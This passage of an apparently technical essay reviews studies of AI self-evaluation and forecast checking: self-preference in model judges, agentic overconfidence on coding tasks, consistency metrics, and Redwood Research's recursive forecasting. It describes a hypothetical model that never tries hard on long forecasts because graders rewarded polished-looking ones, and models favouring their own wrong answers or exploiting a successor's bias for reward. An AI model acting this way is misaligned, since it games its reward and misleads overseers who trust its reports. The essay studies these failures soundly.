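*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model had written which answer. Models that solved more problems also preferred their own answers more often, and the strongest models were mostly right to do so. When exactly one of two mathematical answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 97 percent of the time.

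But when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 73 percent on factual questions. Both results can be true because strong models are rarely wrong. If a model is right in 96 of 100 comparisons and its rival is right in the other 4, a model that always chooses itself will be correct 96 percent of the time but detect none of its mistakes. A retrospective check is meant to find those mistakes, so the share it detects matters more here than the share of its choices that are correct. Chen and colleagues found that models favored their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before the verdict.

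*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that weak models favour themselves too. Qwen models gave the weakest answers on the panel and almost never put themselves first, but each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The study also shows that rankings can reveal self-preference that scores hide. Relative to the outside judges' scores, a GPT model called Terra scored itself more harshly than any other judge scored itself, yet it ranked its own answers above 94 percent of competing answers.

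Nobody knows how far these results apply to a bare probability, which has no style for a model to recognise. They are more worrying for written advice and explanations. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies self-preference on such open-ended tasks and explores response style as a way to reduce it. The council could have another model rewrite all the advice in the same style before asking for ratings, but the original adviser might still favour its own reasoning.

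### Success estimates before and after a task

In the closest available test of the whole check, researchers ask an AI agent how likely it is to complete a task, ask again once the work is done, and compare both estimates with the actual result. The two estimates are minutes apart instead of years, and they concern the model's own success rather than an event in the outside world.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran this test on 100 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One copy of a model tried to fix the software. Other copies, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. The copies that judged the finished fix saw the task and the fix, but not the earlier estimate. The researchers told some of these copies to look for bugs before answering.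 The table shows the average estimates.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the attempt, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

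The average estimates from GPT and Opus were 34 to 39 points too high both before and after the attempt. They moved by only about 3 points, so an evaluator who compared only the averages would think well of both models. Gemini's average moved by 22 points, which correctly suggests a problem but is much less than its initial overestimate of 77 points.

The later estimates weren't clearly better, even though the copies that made them could examine the finished work. The Brier score got worse for GPT (from 0.33 to 0.40) and Opus (from 0.34 to 0.36), and improved for Gemini (from 0.77 to 0.65). Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than all six of these scores.

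The later estimates also distinguished successes from failures no better than the earlier ones. The chance that a random success received a higher estimate than a random failure fell from 62 to 58 percent for GPT, from 64 to 55 for Opus and from 53 to 51 for Gemini, where guessing would give 50. With only 100 tasks, these falls could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement one would expect from seeing the finished fix.

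Comparing a forecast with a later judgment can penalize the more accurate of the two. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the model estimated a 45 percent chance of success, because the agent might not identify the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible-looking fix, another copy of the same model estimated 82 percent. The fix failed. Treating the later number as the truth would make the first estimate seem 37 points too low, although it was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.20 against 0.67. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent fix makes the model more confident and leads it to give less weight to the difficulty of the task.

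Opus's average confidence fell from 64 to 17 percent during the work and then returned to 61, whereas a rational forecaster's revisions should average roughly zero over many tasks. Some of the swing may come from differences between the prompts used at each stage. The drop was also nearly useless for spotting failures, because confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded. Testing the average revision during the work would therefore have shown that something was wrong with Opus's estimates, but not that the right average was 27 percent.

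Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested ten models on 499 programming tasks and asked each model after every step for a new estimate of its chance of success. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. For four of the ten, the estimate after submission separated successes from failures significantly better than the first estimate did. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

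The Sonnet models' early revisions contained useful information. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they failed, so for a while their estimates distinguished the two more accurately. Later, confidence on the failed tasks rose to match. Forecasts about the world may follow the same pattern, and if they do, an evaluator would learn more from several revisions than from one comparison at the end.

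Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested people as well as models in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. In two quizzes, participants estimated their score after a short practice round and again after the last question, without learning which answers were right. The first quiz had 22 questions on subjects such as sport and video games. The second had 30 questions about an unnamed university, based on data that wasn't online. Each model took each quiz 100 times.

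| Quiz and participant | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **22 questions** | | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 16.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.7 | 13.2 |
| People | 11.2 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| **30 questions** | | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 22.9 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
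| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 17.5 | 14.1 |
| People | 18.0 | 16.7 | 15.5 |

On the second quiz, ChatGPT and Haiku changed their average estimates least, and their first estimates were the worst. Gemini changed its estimate most, but its first one was only about a point too high, and the revision made it less accurate. On the first quiz, ChatGPT again changed least and was far off, but Gemini had both the largest change and the worst first estimate. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are reason enough not to assume that a small change means a good forecast.

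In a drawing game with 20 sketches, Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised fewer than one on average. It had predicted that it would get 10 right, and afterwards it estimated that it had got 14. People's estimates in the same game became more accurate with experience.

Models may estimate their accuracy better when forecasting outside events than when judging their own work. Cash and colleagues also had chatbots predict American football games and estimate how many predictions would be correct. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated 67 percent and got 66. Google's Bard estimated 66 percent and got 57. For nine Oscar categories, Gemini estimated that it would get 6.1 right on average, which matched its actual result. These tests were small, covering nine or ten weeks of football and one awards ceremony, but they suggest that the huge overconfidence on programming tasks may not apply to every kind of forecast.

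### Reducing shared error

Hiding the first forecast is easy and stops the system from adjusting its later judgment to match, but the later judgment can still be overconfident. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the copies that judged the finished work were 34 to 55 points too confident, even though they never saw the earlier estimate.

Using a different model as judge helps only if the judge makes different mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini each judge 25 fixes by GPT and 25 by Gemini. GPT gave its own fixes an average 74 percent chance of success and Gemini's 51 percent. Gemini also rated GPT's fixes higher, at 91 percent compared with 72 percent for its own. GPT performed better on the full set of tasks, which may explain part of both gaps, though self-preference may also have contributed to GPT's. All four averages were too high, so changing the judge did not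 remove the overconfidence.

A panel of models can also agree on the wrong answer. Before the attempts, all three models in that study agreed in 87 percent of cases on whether the task was more likely to succeed or fail, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. Cash and colleagues found that in the first quiz, all but one pair of models tended to be overconfident on the same questions, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.83. People's overconfidence had almost no relation to the models'. But in the drawing game, people and ChatGPT tended to be overconfident on the same sketches, with a correlation of 0.91, so human judges can share a model's errors too.

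Accuracy is a better reason to choose a judge than an unfamiliar name. Chen and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems also tended to be better at judging other answers, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. An evaluator could shortlist the models that forecast best on resolved questions, then pick those whose errors are least correlated with the original system's.

Asking the judge to look for faults also helps. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, it lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell about as much on successes as on failures, so the instruction only made it more cautious. Estimates from Gemini and Opus fell more on failures, which suggests that they found real bugs, though the sample was too small to be sure. A judge of the tram forecast could similarly list what might delay the opening before giving a probability.

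Evaluators can detect some overconfidence without knowing the outcome. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates between language models and, after every round, privately asked each side to estimate its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so if both estimates are 70 percent, they are 40 points too high in total. The method doesn't show which side's estimate is further off, and it works only for questions where one model's success is another's failure.

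In general, measuring errors that every judge shares requires real outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues used actual results to fit a correction to GPT's estimates after the attempt, which cut the average gap between stated confidence and success rate from 42 points to 1. The correction would probably do somewhat worse on new tasks. GPT's estimates were also little better than guesswork at separating failures from successes. This kind of correction can't improve that, because it corrects the level of confidence without changing how the estimates rank the tasks.

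Showing a model its past results does not reliably correct its overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and told them the result of each one they accepted. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Every model still overestimated its chances of success after nine contracts.

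An evaluator needs more outcomes to detect a smaller bias. With 25 independent questions, the standard error of the observed success rate is at most 10 percentage points, so an average overconfidence of 35 points would be obvious. Detecting a bias of 5 points at two standard errors can take 400 questions, and more if their outcomes are correlated. The evaluator should choose the questions at random rather than check only those where the earlier and later judgments disagree, because shared errors are most likely to be hidden where the judgments agree.

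## Comparison with consistency checks made at one moment

An evaluator who doesn't want to wait for a later judgment can ask a system several related questions today and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose that in January 2027 a system gives the tram line a 70 percent chance of opening by the end of 2028 and an 80 percent chance of opening by the end of June 2028. A line that opens by June has also opened by December, so at least one answer is wrong, and the evaluator knows this long before either deadline.

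A same-moment consistency check changes the question and holds the system's information fixed, whereas a check over time repeats the question after the information has changed. Researchers have compared same-moment checks with real outcomes several times, so there is better evidence of how useful they are than there is for checks over time.

### Checking answers that nobody can mark

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted a way to find mistakes in systems more capable than the people checking them. People who don't know the right answers to two questions often still know how those answers must be related. For example, a model that gave Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup should have given it at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. If it gave a lower number, at least one of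 the two answers was wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

Rotating a chessboard without pawns or castling rights does not change who is winning, but Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, sometimes gave the rotated position very different odds. Large discrepancies were rare in random positions, but a search for bad cases found up to nine times as many. A strong forecaster that passes a few hundred random checks may therefore still make some serious mistakes.

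Fluri and his colleagues then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on forecasting questions. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100 percent, but in 11 percent of cases the total was off by more than 20 points. Its answers to paraphrases of the same question differed by more than 20 points in 12.5 percent of cases. It also predicted that some quantities would move in impossible directions, such as the 100 metres world record getting slower.

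GPT-4 seemed to do worst on Bayes' rule, with strong violations in 59 percent of cases, but this check had a lower threshold for a strong violation than the others. The rule requires *P*(*A* | *B*)*P*(*B*) to equal *P*(*B* | *A*)*P*(*A*), and a difference of 4 points between the two products was enough to count as strong.

Both models are long obsolete. The more lasting result is that reducing one kind of inconsistency did not reduce the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its failure rate on opposites fell from 11 to 3 percent, but its failure rate on paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17 percent and its failure rate on Bayes' rule did not improve.

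### The arbitrage metric

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules and tested whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could make from it, so that they could add up violations of different rules.

The arbitrage metric treats the forecaster's probabilities as market prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from *a* to *b* earns ln(*b*/*a*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it doesn't. If the prices are inconsistent, the trader can make money whatever happens. The metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

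Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60 percent chance of winning a presidential election. The trader moves both prices to 50 percent. If the Democrats win, the trader loses 0.182 on the Democrats' price, because ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the Republicans' price, for a profit of 0.041. The profit is the same if the Republicans win, and higher if anyone else does. No other pair of prices guarantees a larger profit, so the inconsistency of these two forecasts is 0.041.

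For any event with probability *p* whose opposite has probability *r*, the metric is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*)).

Paleka and his co-authors count a set of forecasts as failing if the metric is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the score when two opposite events are given probabilities of 50 and 60 percent. Probabilities of 89 and 1 percent also add up to ten points away from 100, but they score 0.057. The larger penalty makes sense because the first forecast implies an 11 percent chance of the opposite event, while the second gives that event only 1 percent.

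A forecaster's answers also vary at random, and giving a candidate a 48 percent chance in one run and 50 percent in the next doesn't justify discarding the forecaster. A second measure, the frequentist metric, therefore compares each violation with the random error of a hypothetical forecaster that estimates probabilities by simulating the world many times.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

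Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles. All resolved in the spring and summer of 2024, after the models' training ended. GPT-4o wrote the related questions, including combinations such as "Will both of these happen?" Another step scored possible pairings for relevance, to avoid combining unrelated topics such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest, and a further check rejected sets without the right logical relationship.

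Each forecaster answered every question separately, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another. The dozen or so forecasters were based on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and none could search the web.

The table shows the correlation between violations of each rule, measured by arbitrage, and Brier scores. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

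| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and its opposite add up to 100 percent | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If *A* implies *B*, *A* is no more likely than *B* | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) = *P*(*A* or *B*) + *P*(*A* and *B*) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| *P*(*A* and *B*) lies within the limits set by *P*(*A*) and *P*(*B*) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
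| *P*(*A* or *B*) lies within the limits set by *P*(*A*) and *P*(*B*) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| *P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B* but not *A*) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*) = *P*(*A* and *B*) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence: *P*(*A*) is the average of its values given *B* and given not *B* | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

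The rules that multiply conditional probabilities did best, probably because they are hard to satisfy without reasoning. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything passes the tests for opposites, paraphrases and expected evidence, but fails the multiplication rule because 50 percent of 50 percent is 25 percent, not 50.

The overall correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. With only a dozen forecasters, several of which used the same model with different prompts, a correlation of 0.49 could easily be due to chance. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. Error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions, so the arbitrage metric was only a slightly better guide to accuracy than an exam with no forecasting in it. The frequentist metric correlated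 more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

These results are for models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the tests of opposites. According to FutureSearch, frontier agents in 2026 rarely fail such simple tests outright, which makes the tests less useful for distinguishing between good systems.

### Adjusting forecasts to make them consistent

The prices that earn the trader the guaranteed profit are a consistent set of forecasts. For the two parties given 60 percent each, these prices are 50 percent each. Paleka and colleagues used these prices to correct GPT-4o-mini's answers, sometimes repeating the correction on forecasts they had already corrected. The table shows the results on the news questions.

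| Rules used for the correction | Brier score after one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Opposites | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrases | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Opposites and paraphrases | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.172 | 0.173 |

Correcting for opposites made the forecasts less accurate. Four rounds of correction reduced violations of the rule for opposites by almost 90%, but average inconsistency across all ten rules rose by half. The paraphrase correction may have helped simply by averaging two noisy answers to the same question. Paleka and his co-authors concluded that the corrections did not reliably improve accuracy.

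An example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* shows why consistency alone is a poor guide to correcting forecasts. A system gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts contradict each other, since any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 45 percent. If the right answers are 50 and 40 percent, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30 percent, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it worse.

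That study tried a different remedy on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. A smaller model, trained on resolved questions, read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and produced new forecasts. Its training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and penalised moving far from the original forecasts. The test used 1,587 later questions from ForecastBench.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
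|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% |
| Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster | −6.6% |
| Trained model | −9.3% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Trained model without the reward for consistency | −9.7% |
| Trained model shown ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% |

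The trained model also reduced inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent, depending on the rule. But removing the reward for consistency, or the related questions themselves, did not significantly change accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from reading the reasoning and learning from outcomes. Rewarding accuracy but not consistency still removed about half of the violations of the rule that probabilities must add up to 100 percent.

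### The expected-evidence rule

One of the ten rules comes close to a check over time. The expected-evidence rule is

*P*(*A*) = *P*(*A* | *B*)*P*(*B*) + *P*(*A* | not *B*)*P*(not *B*),

which is the martingale property for a single finding, *B*. It asks now for the beliefs the system would hold after each possible discovery, and requires them to average out to its present belief.

In January 2027, the council could ask the tram forecaster how likely the tunnel is to flood that year. Suppose the system gives a flood a 25 percent chance, and gives the line a 40 percent chance of opening on time if the tunnel floods and an 80 percent chance if it does not. The weighted average is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 80 = 70 percent, which matches its forecast for opening on time, so the system passes the check.

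Passing a consistency check at one moment shows that the system's present beliefs fit together, but not that it will revise them as planned. Suppose a system gives an event a 70 percent chance, or 40 percent if there is a flood. If the flood happens and the system moves from 70 to 60 percent, the revision might look sensible on its own, but it looks far too small compared with the recorded 40 percent. Paleka and colleagues left out a separate test of updating because their rules already covered conditional probabilities. But if a person or model doesn't always follow its own plans, its later revision may not match its conditional forecast, so the evaluator needs both.

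A mismatch on one question doesn't prove an error. By the time the system forecasts again, it will know how bad the flood was and how quickly the contractor responded, and these details could justify 60 percent. The effects of such details should average out over many questions if the system judged their likelihood correctly. The evaluator can therefore group the cases in which the expected finding occurred and test whether the later forecasts differ on average from the recorded conditional ones.

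A system can also pass the expected-evidence test by ignoring the condition. If it answers 70 percent with the flood, 70 percent without it and 70 percent overall, the conditional answers average exactly to the overall one. The study by Paleka and his co-authors included a set of questions on whether the space industry's annual revenue would pass $1 trillion if the Democrats won the House of Representatives, and if they didn't. A sensible forecaster would give nearly the same answer either way, so passing shows almost nothing. This may be one reason the rule correlates only weakly with accuracy. Evaluators should choose findings that ought to change the forecast a lot, and check that the conditional answers differ.

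### Worldview consistency

Forecasts can obey the laws of probability and still make no sense together. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an agent that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8 percent, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7 percent. These forecasts are formally consistent, because Austria is one of those countries and its probability is lower than the total. But they imply that if Russia does invade such a country, there is an 87.5 percent chance that it invades Austria.

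FutureSearch uses a model to find conflicts of this kind. The model reviews an agent's forecasts in groups, identifies the assumptions they share and changes the forecasts that don't fit. In the Austrian example it would raise the first number a little and lower the second a lot. The company measures inconsistency by how many percentage points the review moves the average forecast, so a lower number means a more coherent worldview. The review works in date order, so it never uses questions from after the date of the forecast.

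FutureSearch had a practical reason to want such a measure. The most accurate agent it tested was clearly ahead, but the next four were too close to rank by scoring their predictions against outcomes. On about 1,900 questions, the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by 0.0005 (p = 0.85), and FutureSearch expects that a test several times larger would still show a tie.

In the 2026 study, nine agents answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions in a backtest. The review changed the forecasts of the most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, by an average of 0.96 points, and those of the least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, by 2.04. These were also the most and least accurate agents. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Differences in consistency were statistically significant at the usual level for 26 of the 36 pairs of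 agents, compared with 22 for differences in Brier scores.

The repaired forecasts were slightly better for all nine agents, by 0.0003 to 0.0031 on the Brier scale, and four of the improvements were individually significant. The less consistent agents gained most, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the size of the changes and the improvement. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* adds that the review leaves most forecasts unchanged because their questions have no related questions to compare with. The forecasts it did change improved by 0.0048 on average. The review costs a few dollars, compared with a few thousand for the research behind the forecasts.

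This is the best evidence so far that consistency at one moment can rank strong forecasters, but it comes from a company that sells the review as part of its forecasting product. The sample is also very small. Even if the nine agents were independent, a rough 95 percent interval for the correlation would run from 0.4 to 0.97, and they are not fully independent, since some use the same model in different software. The measure separates more pairs of agents than the Brier score does, which shows that it is precise but not that it correctly identifies the better agent.

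The measure also depends on the reviewing model's opinions. Probability theory alone can't show that Russia is unlikely to invade Austria, so the reviewer has to know something about the world to see a problem. An agent's forecasts might need few changes because they are coherent, or because they resemble what the reviewer would have said. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents that agree with it will tend to be more accurate anyway, much as agents close to a crowd's forecast do. FutureSearch could test for this dependence by repeating the study with several reviewers, including weak ones, and checking whether the ranking changes.

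Opus 5's training ended in May 2026, closer to the dates of the questions than any other agent's. FutureSearch looked for signs that the model remembered outcomes and found none, but calls Opus 5's position more provisional than the others'.

FutureSearch sees no reason the method should work better for 30-day questions than for 30-year ones. The study doesn't test this, since its questions resolve within weeks or months. The company argues that a set of forecasts can be consistent but wrong only if each is defensible on its own and all are wrong in a coordinated way, which it thinks takes effort.

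Errors can be consistent with each other more easily than this implies, because a single false assumption can produce many of them. A forecaster that underestimated AI in early 2026 would have given low probabilities to an AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, to AI finding other important proofs, and to mathematicians changing how they work as a result. Each forecast would have seemed reasonable, and together they would have been consistent but wrong. Long-range forecasts are probably more prone to this, because they depend more on a few broad assumptions and less on current news.

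### Errors that each method can reveal

The table compares same-moment checks on related questions with repeated forecasts on one question.

| Error | Same-moment check | Check over time |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between answers | Revealed | Revealed, but can look like overreaction |
| Contradictory answers to related questions | Revealed | Missed |
| Overstating whichever outcome the question names | Revealed by asking about the opposite | Cancels out |
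| Revising too much or too little after news | Missed | Revealed over many questions |
| A false belief that later evidence corrects | Missed | Revealed once the evidence arrives |
| A false belief that the system keeps | Missed | Missed |
| Answering 50 percent to everything | Revealed by some rules | Missed |

The system's answers in January 2027 can draw only on information it has then, no matter how many related questions the council asks. If it estimates that 90 percent of tram lines open on time, it can apply that figure to every line in the country without contradicting itself. A year later, some news of delays will have arrived, and if the system takes that news into account, its forecasts will fall on average.

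Same-moment checks can prove that a system made a mistake, by finding two answers that cannot both be right, whereas a large revision in a later judgment is not proof of a mistake. They also require only one model, rather than an old model and its successor.

Neither method can detect a false belief that stays the same and fits the system's other beliefs. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* notes that in comparisons over time, without real outcomes, a system could make arbitrary predictions as long as they agreed with its later ones. Using both methods makes such errors harder to sustain, because the false belief has to fit the system's answers to many questions and remain unchanged after a year of news. But a model that interprets the news through the same false belief can still pass both checks.

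The correlations with Brier scores, like those for the Martingale Score, compare whole systems, so they are little help in identifying which of one system's forecasts to distrust. FutureSearch's repairs are a partial exception, since the forecasts that the review changed became more accurate on average.

### Using both methods together

An evaluator who plans to ask a question again later can prepare by collecting more than one number at the start. For the tram line, the council would ask eight questions. Two would be the chance of opening on time and the chance of opening late. For the other six, the council would choose two events that might happen within the year, such as a flood and a strike, and ask how likely each is and what the forecast would be with and without it.

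A year later, the council would ask all the questions again in a new session, except those about events already settled. It should first check whether the new answers are consistent with each other. If the system now gives a 40 percent chance of opening on time and an 80 percent chance of opening late, the later judgment is too unreliable to use against the earlier one. If the answers are consistent, the council can compare the new forecast with the one the system predicted it would make after a flood. If the system underestimated the chance of the flood, that would show up separately, in its flood forecasts across many tunnels.

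The cost is manageable. FutureSearch estimates that a researched forecast costs about a dollar, so asking eight questions five times each would cost about $40 per tram line, or $4,000 for a hundred lines. Researching each line once and reusing the stored results for all the questions would be much cheaper, but it would hide any variation caused by the research.

Nobody knows how much weight each check should get. An evaluator could find out by testing, on resolved questions, whether the two checks together predict Brier scores better than either does alone. If contradictory answers and bad revisions mostly come from the same random noise, the second check will add little, and averaging repeated answers may be a better use of the budget.

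Some of the material for a longer trial already exists. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues created 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028, combined them into 3,000 sets of related questions and tested GPT-4o on them. An evaluator could ask a current model the same questions, identify which of GPT-4o's forecasts look worst by each method, and score them all in 2028. This would show whether either check can detect bad forecasts four years ahead, which no study of the two methods has yet tested.

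Forecasting products with built-in consistency repairs can interfere with such a test. FutureSearch's review is on by default and can draw on a customer's earlier forecasts. *World Modeling*, FutureSearch's customer guide, recommends turning the review off when running the same question several times, because otherwise "later runs are pulled toward earlier ones". If an evaluator left it on, the system's forecasts would change less over the year, partly because it had consulted the old ones. The evaluator should also keep the unrepaired answers, since a repair can remove contradictions that would have shown which forecasts to doubt.

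## Training or rewarding a model to match its later judgments

If an evaluator only records a model's forecasts, a close match between a forecast and the model's later judgment is at least weak evidence that the forecast was good. But once a developer trains the model to produce such matches, a close match may only mean that the model has learned to give answers that are easy to repeat.

In April 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a reward of this kind called recursive forecasting. The proposal describes a hypothetical model in 2032, Requiem, whose developers trained it with rewards given soon after each answer. They could check forecasts against reality only up to about a month ahead, so another model graded longer forecasts on how good they looked. Requiem's one-month forecasts are excellent, but its three-month forecasts, despite their polished reasoning, are less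 accurate than expected from its short-range record. Requiem is capable of better three-month forecasts, but its training never rewarded it for trying to make them.

### The chain of forecasts

Recursive forecasting replaces one distant forecast with several short ones. For an election on 7 November, the developer asks three questions.

| Date | Question | The reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What will you forecast on 7 September about your 7 October forecast? | The September answer |
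| 7 September | What will you forecast on 7 October about the election? | The October answer |
| 7 October | Who will win? | The election result |

Each answer can be a probability that a particular candidate wins, and every reward arrives within about a month. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *higher order forecasts* suggested a similar approach for human forecasters. Someone forecasting an event in 2050 has little incentive to work hard, but could be paid next year for predicting next year's forecast.

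### Temporal-difference learning

The proposal resembles temporal-difference learning. Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) explains the method with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday a 75 percent chance. The ordinary method corrects both forecasts only after Saturday's weather is known. A temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast arrives. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the term "bootstrapping" for correcting one learned estimate with another.

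The update rule is

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)],

where *V*(*s*) is the estimate in the present situation, *V*(*s*′) is the next estimate, *r* is any reward received in between, *γ* is a discount on later rewards and *α* is the learning rate. In the election example there is no discount and no reward from the world before the result, so each forecast simply moves a fraction *α* of the way towards the next one. The last forecast moves towards the result, 1 or 0.

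Suppose the forecasts are 50, 60 and 80 percent, and *α* is 0.1. The table compares the updated forecasts with those from ordinary training, which moves every forecast towards the result.

| Month | Forecast | Chain, candidate wins | Ordinary, candidate wins | Chain, candidate loses | Ordinary, candidate loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 50% | 51% | 55% | 51% | 45% |
| September | 60% | 62% | 64% | 62% | 54% |
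| October | 80% | 82% | 82% | 72% | 72% |

If the candidate loses, the chain still raises the August and September forecasts. That is reasonable if 80 percent was right in October and the loss was bad luck. If October's forecast was overconfident, the earlier ones have moved in the wrong direction. The loss lowers October's forecast now, but it doesn't affect September's until the next similar election, or August's until the one after that.

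Sutton argues that learning from successive forecasts is usually faster despite this delay, and proves that it converges on the right answers in some special cases. A later forecast is a less noisy target than a yes-or-no result. In the example, the August forecast was 50 points below the value for a win. That error is the sum of the later changes of 10, 20 and 20 points, and the chain assigns each forecast only the change that follows it.

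Redwood Research is more interested in motivating a model to use its existing forecasting skill than in teaching it to forecast. It therefore hopes the method will work fairly well before any training, as long as the model knows how it will be rewarded.

### Why honesty should pay

The argument works backward from the outcome. In October the model's reward depends on what happens, so under the Brier score its best answer is the probability given its evidence. In September the model is scored against the October forecast, so its best answer is the average October forecast it expects. If the October forecast will be honest, that average is the probability the September evidence supports. The same reasoning applies to August. If the August model could foresee a mistake in October, the October model would have a reason to avoid it.

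Training a model to report the average of its possible later forecasts requires a reward based on squared distance, or another score that favours the average. Suppose a model makes a forecast in September, and its October forecast of the same event will be 90 percent with probability 0.6 and 30 percent otherwise. The average is 66 percent, which is the best September answer under squared distance. If the reward depended on absolute distance, the best answer would be 90 percent.

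Later versions must also be at least as good at detecting mistakes as earlier ones, an assumption Redwood Research states in a footnote. A successor usually has more knowledge, but new training can give it a bias that the older model can detect and the successor can't. Suppose the September model can predict that its successor will give too much weight to televised debates and estimate 70 percent when the right figure is 60. The September model then earns more reward by answering 70.

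Finally, each version must pursue only its own reward. Suppose September's forecast was 60 percent and October's evidence supports 80 percent. If the October model also tries to improve the September forecast's score, it will choose the probability *p* that minimises (*p* − 0.6)² + (*p* − 0.8)², which is 70 percent. The proposal concerns models that pursue only rewards that come soon but, according to the proposal, later models in a chain may look further ahead because of training on longer tasks.

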